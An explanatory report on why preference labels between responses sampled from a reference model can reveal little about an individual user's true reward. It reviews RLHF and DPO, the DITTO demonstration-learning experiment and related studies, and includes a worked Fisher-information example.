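# Preference data sampled from a reference model: what it can miss about a user's true reward

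## What is preference data, and where do the compared responses come from?

Preference data records, for each prompt, two or more responses and which one was judged better. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then to improve from comparisons, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparisons are attractive because judging an answer is easier than writing one. In their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to capture in one correct answer, but people can often say which of two answers they like more.

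The running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. A person asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. This comparison ranks the two replies but gives no direct information about a reply that neither model wrote, such as the bare name "Ramaphosa", which the person might have liked best.

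In the standard set-up, a model writes the responses that users compare. If that model almost never writes what a particular user wants, the user can label many pairs without ever seeing it. The question here is how much we can still learn from the labels about what the user wants.

### The model as a policy

Researchers treat a language model as a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The situation is a prompt $x$, the action is a whole response $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. Models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of a response is a product over its $T$ tokens, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Large Language Model Post-Training*:

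$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product of token probabilities shrinks fast as a response gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 200-token email a probability of 0.9, the whole email has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. At 0.5 per token, the figure is around $10^{-60}$. Any single long response is therefore improbable, but that alone does no harm, because many wordings may serve a user equally well. The important quantity is the total probability of all the responses the user would like. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, yet whole sequences can be astronomically improbable. A whole style of writing can also be that improbable if the model gives it a low probability in sentence after sentence.

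The *reference model* is the instruction-following model that preference training starts from, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The *candidate responses* are the outputs that a judge compares for one prompt. The judge may be the user, a paid annotator or another model, and the judge's verdict is the *preference label*. Theory assumes that a *true reward* $r^*(x,y)$ underlies the labels, which is the score a given user would assign to any response, including those the user has never seen. This score cannot be observed directly and has to be inferred during training.

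In most published work, the reward represents the pooled preferences of many annotators. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) treat it as one individual's objective. The choice matters because a model already trained to please the average annotator will produce plenty of responses that suit that annotator, but may produce none that suit a particular user. For example, if a user writes blunt, two-line emails and wants a model to do the same, the reference model may offer two courteous four-paragraph emails, and the user can only say which is less bad.

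### From labels to a trained model

The usual link between reward and label is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that response $A$ beats response $B$ a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The response with the higher reward usually wins, and a larger reward gap makes it more likely to win. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. In the two-stage form of RLHF, developers use this formula to fit a *reward model*, a network that scores any prompt and response. They choose the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

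The formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Zhao proves that adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. Two dreadful emails with rewards 1 and 2 therefore have the same label probabilities as two fine ones with rewards 8 and 9, so the labels can be used to rank the emails but not to tell whether either is good.

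The model makes other simplifying assumptions too. In its basic form, it assumes that all annotators share one reward, which Liu and colleagues consider unrealistic for most datasets. This assumption matters less when there is only one user. The model also rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) note in *The Importance of Online Data*.

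With a reward in hand, training looks for a policy that scores well without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The second term penalizes the new policy for moving away from the reference model, and the weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. To compute it, take the ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference model, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's responses. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from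 collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal policy's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The reference model's probability can therefore matter a lot. Suppose the reference model writes a blunt two-line email once in a thousand tries, and the user's reward is 5 for such an email and 0 for anything else. The ideal policy then writes blunt emails 13% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. If the reference model instead writes them once in a billion tries, the ideal policy writes them only about twice in a hundred thousand tries, even with $\beta = 0.5$. A response with probability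 zero under the reference model also has probability zero under the ideal policy, however high its reward.

All of that arithmetic presumes that the reward is already known, so the difficulty of learning it from labels comes on top.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. They solved the equation above for the reward. It comes out as $\beta\, g^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $g^*(y)$ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the ideal policy makes the response than the reference model does. The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing more than that difference. Write $y_w$ for the response the judge chose, $y_l$ for the one the judge rejected, and $g_\theta$ for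 the same logarithm with the model in training in place of the ideal policy. The loss is then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Minimising the loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. The updates are largest for pairs that the current model ranks the wrong way round.

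This loss does not require $y_w$ or $y_l$ to have been generated by the reference model, which appears only inside $g_\theta$, as a baseline. Song and colleagues therefore use a separate symbol, $\mu$, for the distribution the candidates come from, and they note that some, but not all, earlier work sets $\mu$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

### Who writes the candidates

In the standard recipe, the model that generates the compared responses is also the reference model used in training. Rafailov and colleagues describe drawing two responses to every prompt independently from the reference model, having people label which they prefer, and then training on the result. When they reuse a public dataset and cannot get the model that generated it, they first train a stand-in on the preferred responses to keep the reference model close to the data. Recent systems still follow this pattern. For example,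 *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent of the same name, whose fine-tuned starting model made several attempts at each task. The developers then paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest, which gave them about 21,000 pairs.

Other developers use responses from outside models. For each prompt, the recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) draws four models at random from a pool, and it adds some pairs in which one response comes from the Tülu starting model and the other from an outside model. The open model Olmo 3 relies more heavily on outside models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which analyses Olmo 3's training, 125,000 of its pairs set a response from Qwen3-32B against one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model's response is automatically labelled as chosen, without a judge reading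 the pair. The developers wanted a large gap in quality between the two responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt, which used better models to write the responses, brought no improvement over the previous generation's data, probably because the paired responses had become too similar in quality.

Another option is *on-policy* sampling, which draws new candidates from the model as it changes during training. Zhao and colleagues separate two distinctions that are easily confused. Data is on-policy if the current model wrote the responses, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else. It is online if the dataset keeps growing during training, and offline if the dataset is fixed. A batch of responses from the reference model is hard to classify because it comes from the model as it was when training began and becomes slightly more outdated with every update. *Tulu 3* counts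 samples from its starting model as on-policy, but under the stricter definition they are on-policy only until the first update.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, suggests that it matters which model wrote the responses. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained on pairs of its own responses. When trained on pairs written by another model, aya-3B, it never gained more than 1.7 points and often stayed flat or got slightly worse. But *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes gains in helpfulness from the Qwen3 kind of pair, in which the trained model wrote neither response, once the developers had switched off two load-balancing mechanisms that interfered with DPO.

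People can also write candidate responses. A *demonstration* is a response that the user wrote or edited to show the behaviour they want, and Shaikh and colleagues build comparisons by ranking a handful of demonstrations above whatever the model produces. Zhao lists human-written alternatives among the possible sources of rejected responses, along with earlier checkpoints of the model and generators built to misbehave. The source of the rejected responses limits what a reward model can learn. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format and refusal but little about subtle truthfulness.

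Who labels the responses is a separate question from where they come from. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model does the labelling, but this alone does not change which responses are available for comparison.

### Three meanings of "distribution shift"

Papers on preference training use the phrase "distribution shift" for several different situations, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

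Sometimes the prompts differ from those in the training data, which Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call prompt shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They tested its effect by training reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then evaluating them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles.

Lin and colleagues use the term "response shift" for cases where the prompts stay the same but the responses differ from those the reward was learned from. To test this, they trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, and had versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses to prompts from the same collection. The reward implicit in a DPO-trained model did worse than a separate reward model under both kinds of shift. In a broader set of tests that mixed the two, the separate model beat the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on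 familiar data and over 90% on unfamiliar data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also varied prompts, responses or both, and measured both a reward model's accuracy and how well its confidence matched that accuracy.

Training itself causes response shift. It moves the policy towards high-reward responses, so the reward model ends up scoring text that was rare in its own training data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this "policy-induced distribution shift" with the exponential reweighting from the closed-form solution above. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the best-known result, due to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, that if a policy is optimized far enough against an imperfect reward model, quality by a more trustworthy measure eventually falls, even while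 the learned score may keep rising.

This report is concerned with the remaining sense, in which Shaikh and colleagues describe samples from a reference model as out-of-distribution relative to the user's true reward. A reward is a scoring function and has no distribution of its own, so the distribution meant here is that of an expert policy, the policy that earns the highest expected reward from that user. They assume that the user's demonstrations come from this policy. The samples are out-of-distribution because the expert policy would almost never write them. The reference model also almost never produces the responses that the expert policy would. Theorists use the word *coverage* for how much probability the sampling model gives to the best policy's responses.

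Unlike response shift, which grows during training, this mismatch with the user exists before the first update. The penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, which limits response shift but preserves the mismatch. The mismatch is also harder to spot. The reference model normally writes courteous four-paragraph emails, so a check for unusual outputs would pass them, and a reward model trained on thousands of them may well rank new ones correctly. They are unusual only compared with what the user would have written, and the dataset contains no examples of that.

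## What did the experiment that raised the problem find?

The claim that labels on a reference model's responses can reveal almost nothing about a user comes from a short test near the end of the paper by Shaikh and colleagues, which appeared in 2024 and then at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Most of the paper is about DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization), a way to fit a model to one person from fewer than ten samples of that person's writing. The paper is also known for DITTO, which a 2026 review, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, lists as a sample-efficient alternative to reinforcement learning. The test compares one person's preference labels with DITTO, so what it can show depends on how DITTO works and how well it performs.

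### How DITTO makes comparisons out of demonstrations

A single user will not label thousands of pairs, and a model fine-tuned for a long time on seven emails tends to overfit them. DITTO builds its comparisons from the demonstrations, so it needs no preference labels.

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The researchers stop it early so that the model picks up some of the user's style without memorizing the examples. The resulting model is both the first version of the policy and the fixed reference model in the DPO loss.

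This model then writes ten responses to each demonstration's prompt, and DITTO ranks all of them below what the user wrote. It does so because the expert policy is defined as the one that earns the highest expected reward from this user, so no other policy can do better on average. A particular response may still be better than the demonstration, but Shaikh and colleagues accept that noise because the method worked well in practice.

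After ten training steps, the updated model writes a new set of responses, and the cycle repeats. If every version of the model improves on the one before, all the text collected so far can be put in a single ranking, with the demonstrations first, then the current model's samples, then those of each earlier version from newest to oldest. Improvement isn't guaranteed at every update, but the researchers found that it usually happened.

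DPO then trains on pairs from this ranking. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current sample, 20% compare a demonstration with an older sample, and 10% compare a newer sample with an older one. With the paper's benchmark settings, a run takes 40 steps of about 24 pairs each, so seven demonstrations produce nearly a thousand comparisons.

In nine out of ten of those comparisons, the preferred response is the user's own text, so the data contains the wanted behaviour from the start, even if the model would never have written it.

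Shaikh and colleagues also prove that DITTO can, in some circumstances, do better than the person it learns from. Let $J(\pi^*)$ be the best attainable value of the objective in the previous section (reward minus the KL penalty), $\bar r_E$ the average reward of the demonstrations, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that DITTO arrives at. Then $\hat\pi$ earns more than the demonstrations whenever

$$J(\pi^*) - \bar r_E \;>\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

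If the best attainable value is higher than the demonstrations' average reward, DITTO can beat plain imitation as long as its policy ends up closer to the optimum than to the reference model. Nobody can check this condition without knowing the true reward, so it explains how DITTO might do better but can't be used to predict when it will.

### How well DITTO works

The main benchmark used 20 authors from two public collections: ten students who wrote emails and essays on controversial topics (CMCC) and ten journalists who wrote news articles (CCAT). The researchers used seven demonstrations from each author to train a separate copy of Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 then compared two outputs with a real text by the author and chose the more similar one. The researchers checked this judge on pairs of human texts, and it picked the right author about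 82% of the time.

They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students used to prompting language models. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and gave two demonstrations for each of two tasks. On the other two, participants compared outputs without knowing which method had produced which, making 320 choices in total. The table shows the percentage of head-to-head comparisons each method won.

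| Method | Students (CMCC) | Journalists (CCAT) | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations, Mistral 7B | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| SPIN, Mistral 7B | 51.6 | 62.1 | – |
| Demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-4 | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| Demonstrations in the prompt, Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 40.4 | – |
| Prompt written by the participant, GPT-4 | – | – | 46.9 |
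| No demonstrations, GPT-4 | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| No demonstrations, Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 18.1 | – |

SPIN, an earlier method, also trains a model to prefer human text to its own, but its developers designed it for thousands of examples. DITTO averages 77.09% over the two benchmarks. Its lead is statistically significant in every comparison except the one on the student texts against GPT-4 with demonstrations in the prompt.

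The rows without demonstrations are the most relevant to this question. GPT-4 was far stronger than Mistral 7B and had already gone through extensive preference training, yet its default emails won only 27.3% of comparisons in the user study. Adding demonstrations to the prompt helped, but phrases such as "greatly appreciate" and "hope this message finds you well" kept appearing. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that earlier preference training had made this style hard to change. The low win rates show that these users did not much like the default style, but the claim about labels depends on how rarely the model would write something they did like, which the win rates don't measure.

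The user study may understate the distance between the participants and the model, because some of the demonstrations that DITTO learned from were probably partly GPT-4's writing. Participants saw a GPT-4 draft and could edit it to make their demonstration, and on average they changed a little under half of it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited model drafts for tasks where personal style mattered to them. The edited texts moved towards each person's unassisted writing but stayed closer to the model's style, although people often felt that the result represented them.

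Shaikh and colleagues also removed or altered parts of DITTO to see what each contributed. When all the samples were generated at the start of training, the win rate on the student texts fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. When they reset the baseline in the DPO loss to the current model at every round, as SPIN does, it fell to 45.8%, which they attributed to overfitting. Removing the comparisons with older samples lowered the win rate by 6.5 points, and removing those between model versions lowered it by 2. The user's own text was on the winning side in all these tests, so out-of-date samples on the losing side reduce performance even when the data includes the wanted behaviour.

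Drawing ten samples per demonstration instead of two also raised win rates by about 21% in relative terms and made them vary less between authors, but drawing more than ten added little. The instruction training that gives Mistral its generic style was essential. A version of Mistral without that training, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, won only 10.4% of comparisons against DITTO, apparently because a handful of demonstrations is too few to teach a model both how to follow instructions and how one person writes.

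### Four demonstrations against 500 labels

For the test of preference labels, one person wrote four demonstrations, two for each of two prompts. One prompt was for an email telling lab mates about a weekend ice cream social. The first demonstration includes the phrase "some EYE SCREAM" and the sentence "It's getting really friggin hot." The second opens with "ATTENTION!!! VERY URGENT!!" and signs off with "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone". Mistral 7B could plausibly generate a very large number of emails without producing one like either of these.

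The other prompt asks for a notice that there will be no seminar next week. Both replies are ordinary, with a greeting, a sentence of news and an invitation to ask questions. An off-the-shelf model could come close to them, except that both mistakenly cancel the seminar "this week". So even in this tiny set, the distance between the user and the model seems to vary a lot between the two tasks.

Shaikh and colleagues compared DITTO, trained on these four texts, with training on preference labels. Mistral 7B wrote pairs of responses, and an annotator, who was also one of the paper's authors, labelled 500 of them. Training on labelled pairs from the unmodified model did not bring performance any closer to DITTO's. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on the same four texts and sampled pairs from that version. Its responses should have been much closer to the user's style, but matching DITTO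 would still have taken more than 500 labels.

The paper's introduction describes this as an order-of-magnitude gain in sample efficiency. The difference between 4 demonstrations and more than 500 labels is over a hundredfold, though writing a demonstration takes much longer than giving a label.

Shaikh and colleagues draw a stronger general conclusion. They write that when a reference model's samples are out-of-distribution relative to the user's true reward, preferences between those samples are "essentially irrelevant". They extend this to Constitutional AI, in which the labelling model follows written principles. Their experiment used human labels and no written principles, so this is an extrapolation they did not test.

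### How much the result can support

Shaikh and colleagues treat the test as preliminary, and it is very small. One annotator, an author of the paper and so hardly neutral, labelled the pairs. The test used one seven-billion-parameter model and one training algorithm. The evaluation used 20 pairs of outputs, and Shaikh and colleagues do not say who judged them.

With 20 pairs, a method that wins half has a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. If the labels had raised the model's true win rate against DITTO from 20% to 35%, measuring it on 20 pairs each time could easily have missed the rise. "No improvement" therefore rules out a large effect of the 500 labels but not a modest one, and "irrelevant" is a stronger claim than the data support.

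A larger evaluation would still leave the cause uncertain, because DITTO and the labelled pairs differ in several ways. The claim is about the first difference, which is that DITTO has the user's text on the winning side. But DITTO also keeps drawing new samples as the model changes, while the labelled pairs came from a fixed model. In the researchers' ablation, removing that resampling lowered performance by 13 points even with the demonstrations kept. DITTO may also have trained on more comparisons, since its benchmark settings produce almost twice as many as the annotator labelled. And a demonstration shows tone, length, vocabulary and layout all at once, while a label records a single choice.

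The comparison between the two sources of pairs is more informative, because the annotation task and the training algorithm stayed the same. The main change was that the model writing the pairs had already seen the demonstrations. Pairs from this fine-tuned model also fell short of DITTO at 500 labels. They should have been far more useful if missing coverage were the whole problem, which suggests that labels are also a slow way to convey a personal style. The comparison is still imperfect, because the fine-tuned model had a head start from learning from the demonstrations before it saw any label.

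The most defensible reading is only that, for one person with a flamboyant email style, a few hundred choices between a small model's drafts were a poor substitute for four examples. That is useful to know in practice. The explanation in terms of distributions is plausible, but this experiment does not separate it from other possible explanations.

### Later comparisons of the same kind

No later study seems to have repeated the same comparison, between one user's demonstrations and that user's labels, on a newer model. The closest is *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025). In that study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote pairs of long answers to questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators chose the better answer in each pair, marked the passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons.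 The same model then rewrote the disliked passages, and the researchers trained on pairs in which the rewrite is preferred to the original.

This design holds more constant than the ice cream test did. The main comparison used 277 pairs of each kind, and one model wrote both the ordinary answers and the rewrites. Four people judged the models' responses to new prompts, and the researchers converted their verdicts into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Training on ordinary preference pairs raised the model's score from 1383 to 1465, while training on pairs of originals and full rewrites raised it to 1612. These scores imply that the model trained on ordinary pairs would beat the untrained one about 62% of the time, and that the model trained on rewrites would beat the one trained on ordinary pairs about 70% of the time.

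The difference was bigger under an automatic judge, which made many more comparisons. Ordinary pairs added 21 points and full rewrites added 262. The rewrite condition also included some supervised fine-tuning on the improved answers, but that step had no visible effect when the researchers tested it alone.

Preference labels on the model's own samples helped only a little, if at all, since the uncertainty around the human scores is wide. The same number of pairs helped much more when one response had been changed to suit the annotator. The annotators had marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and only 0.5 liked ones in each original answer, so they were typically choosing between two answers with several faults each. CH-Wang and colleagues compare ordinary preference training to Darwinian selection, which can only favour traits that already occur in the population.

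Their results support the view that the source of the candidates matters, on a newer model and with annotators who, as far as the paper shows, had no stake in the outcome. They do not reproduce the claim about individual users, because the annotators' feedback was pooled, the task was answering questions rather than writing in a personal voice, and the method used rewrites guided by comments rather than demonstrations. It also took annotators slightly longer. For these long and difficult answers, marking passages as well as choosing took 455 seconds per pair, against 419 for choosing alone. Even with choosing alone, 500 labels would take about 58 hours, and an ordinary user would be unlikely to do that many even if short emails went ten times faster.

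*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes UserAlign, a method with a similar limit. It finds a response that suits a user by asking them to make a series of pairwise choices at inference time. All the responses come from a fixed pool generated in advance, which the method's developers name as a limitation.

The failure in the ice cream test might have occurred partly because DPO often has little effect when the dataset is small. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a sonnet-writing model using DPO with 65 to 325 preference pairs. The best gain over fine-tuning was 0.28 points, on a text-overlap score of about 42, and the largest set of pairs gave no gain. The pairs were built around real sonnets, so a lack of good text is unlikely to be the reason.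 But the small dataset cannot fully explain Shaikh and colleagues' result, because DITTO also used DPO and got good results from four demonstrations.

People also differ in how many labels it takes to learn something about them. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) reports training personal models on up to 100 preference pairs for personas based on public figures. The model for Halle Berry beat its baseline with fewer than 20 pairs, while the one for Donald Trump needed 60. The people are simulated and the target is less demanding than DITTO, but such a wide spread is a reason not to generalize from a single annotator in either direction.

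Other studies have examined how to use a user's text once it is available. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on drafts that a simulated user had edited, either by fine-tuning on the edited versions or by running DPO with each edited version preferred to its draft. It then measured how much editing the new outputs needed. For emails, with a user who corrected everything at once, the normalized amount of editing fell from 0.51 to 0.42 with fine-tuning and to 0.34 with DPO. For summaries, it fell from 0.95 to 0.54 with fine-tuning but rose to 1.08 with DPO. Combining the two losses reduced it to 0.21.

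DITTO's advantage over fine-tuning therefore may not carry over to every task. Misra and colleagues point out that only one response in each of their pairs comes from the reference model, unlike in standard preference data, but they did not compare the two experimentally. In *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, Li et al. (2025) trained on demonstrations and preference labels together and beat existing methods by wide margins, especially when one was much scarcer than the other. Labels may be more useful for supplementing demonstrations than for replacing them.

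DITTO is no longer the best method on its own benchmark. Cho, who had also worked on DITTO, Sharma and colleagues (2025) returned to the same two collections in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*. They chose the authors whose style their GPT-4o judge could identify most reliably. Claude 3 Sonnet, given an author's demonstrations in its prompt and no training, beat DITTO's Mistral 7B in 74% of comparisons on the student texts and 86.5% on the news articles. Against the authors' real writing, DITTO won only 25% and 10% of comparisons, respectively. That makes the ice cream result look worse for preference labels, since the standard they failed to approach was not very high.

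The same study also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both far more capable than Mistral 7B, which gives some idea of whether the underlying gap closes as models improve. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o beat the authors' real texts in 2.5% of comparisons for the students and 6% for the journalists, and Claude 3 Sonnet did so in 0.5% and 10.5%. Their default writing still almost never passed for the authors' own. Cho and colleagues then had the models attempt each task and explain how the attempt differed from the author's version, and kept both the attempt and the explanation in the prompt. With this help, Claude 3 Sonnet beat the real texts in 54.5% and 57% of comparisons. The model could already write in these styles, but it rarely did when it saw only the task, which is how models usually generate the responses for preference data.

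## Why can many comparisons say so little about what a user wants?

The ice cream test was too small to show why 500 labels helped so little. But the explanation Shaikh and colleagues give has a simple mathematical core, which an example with one made-up user is enough to show.

### A weight that cancels

Suppose a user cares about only two things in an email, how clear it is and how playful it is. Score both from 0 to 1, write $c(y)$ for the clarity of an email $y$ and $f(y)$ for its playfulness, and let the true reward be a weighted sum:

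$$r^*(y) = w_c\, c(y) + w_f\, f(y)$$

For this user, $w_c = 2$ and $w_f = 4$, so playfulness counts twice as much as clarity. Training has to estimate both weights from the labels.

The reference model writes two emails about the ice cream social. Email A scores 0.8 for clarity and email B scores 0.3. Neither contains a trace of a joke, so both score 0 for playfulness. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in reward:

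$$r^*(A) - r^*(B) = w_c\,(0.8 - 0.3) + w_f\,(0 - 0) = 0.5\, w_c$$

The playfulness weight cancels, so this user picks A with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. A second user who doesn't care about jokes ($w_f = 0$) would also pick A 73% of the time, and so would a third who strongly dislikes them ($w_f = -4$). If every pair is like this one, the three users produce statistically identical datasets, and 500 million labels are no more use than 500 for telling them apart. The weight would also cancel if both emails scored 0.3 for playfulness.

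Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call a preference "measurable" if the relevant feature varies between the two responses, and "expressed" if the feature also predicts the label. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the dataset can't be used to measure a preference between secular and traditional values. To find out which preferences existing datasets can measure, they trained a small network to break the differences between paired responses into features that people can interpret. Annotators for two of their seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, got the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted for four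 answers with diverse values, and its pairs differ in content, such as whether they recommend eco-friendly options. The way the developers generated the responses largely determined which preferences the labels could capture.

In the email example, the labels don't affect $w_f$, so its value depends only on where it started and any regularization. A real reward model has no separate weight for playfulness. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes a common simplified set-up, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a response's embedding (a network's numerical summary of a text), and notes that many different sets of weights explain the same preferences. This is because a limited number of comparisons can't determine every weight. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, 500 pairs supply at most 500 independent directions of difference, so the labels carry no information about at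 least 3,596 others. The reward for a playful email then depends on how the network generalizes from plain ones. The result could match what the user wants, for instance if the user keeps choosing the slightly less stiff of two stiff emails, but the cancellation argument doesn't guarantee it.

### How much one label can reveal

Statisticians have a measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown weight, called Fisher information. Let $h$ be 1 if the user picks A and 0 if the user picks B, let $p$ be the probability of picking A, and let $\Delta f$ be the difference in playfulness. The log-probability of the observed label is $h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $w_f$ works out as $(h - p)\,\Delta f$. The information is the variance of that slope. Since $h$ is a weighted coin flip with variance $p(1-p)$, one label contributes:

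$$I(w_f) = p(1-p)\,(\Delta f)^2$$

The formula for clarity is the same with $\Delta c$ in place of $\Delta f$. For emails A and B, each label gives $0.197 \times 0.5^2$, or about 0.049, of information about the clarity weight. Information from separate labels adds up, so 500 similar pairs give about 25. The standard error is one over the square root of that, or 0.2, so an estimate of the user's clarity weight, which is 2, would come out between 1.6 and 2.4. The same 500 labels give no information about the playfulness weight, so its standard error is infinite.

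Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the many-feature version of this formula to decide which pairs are worth labelling. The best pairs differ widely in their features but have an uncertain winner. In their analogy, you learn little about either player from a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. They compared eight ways of choosing pairs. The responses came from three open models with two to eight billion parameters, and existing reward models replaced human annotators. The most reliable method was to maximize the determinant of the total information, which is zero whenever the chosen pairs give no information about some direction in feature space.

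This kind of selection is limited to the responses in the pool. If no email in the pool is playful, the determinant is zero no matter which pairs get labels.

### Rare is nearly as bad as absent

A playful email could turn up eventually, since its probability is almost never exactly zero, but it may take a very large number of draws. Labelling 500 pairs means drawing 1,000 emails. If the model writes a playful email once in 1,000 draws, the chance of seeing none is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If it writes one in 100,000 draws, the chance of seeing none is about 99%.

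At the higher of these rates, the user can expect about one pair that sets a playful email against a plain one. If the two are equally clear, the user picks the playful one 98% of the time, so by the formula above the label contributes only 0.018. Estimating the playfulness weight as precisely as the clarity weight would take about 1,400 such pairs. To come across that many, the user would have to label roughly 700,000 pairs, or 70 million if the model writes playfully only once in 100,000 draws. Finding out whether the user likes playfulness at all is much cheaper, because a few mixed pairs may be enough. But at one in 100,000, it still takes about 150,000 labelled pairs to have a 95% chance of meeting even one of them. (Theorists have general sample-size bounds with the same dependence on rarity.)

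A feature can also vary often and still be hard to learn if it always varies along with something else. Suppose the model writes playful emails, but they are always muddled. When the user rejects them, we can't tell whether the jokes or the muddle is the reason. To address this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use a condition from causal inference that they call latent positivity. It requires every combination of the features that matter to have some chance of appearing. In their example, complete answers tend to be long, so short and complete ones are rare.

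Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as this condition weakens. They used UltraFeedback, the public set of comparisons, which includes scores for each response's truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, generated labels from it, and trained reward models on subsets in which the correlation between the two scores varied. The table shows how often the models picked the right response in new pairs. In the last row, the two scores were negatively correlated in the new pairs, unlike in training.

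| Correlation in the training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar pairs (%) | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Accuracy when the correlation is reversed (%) | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Accuracy on similar pairs hardly changed, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third column is close to what developers work with. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical difficulty. With enough data, a reward model could still separate the two features unless the correlation is perfect.

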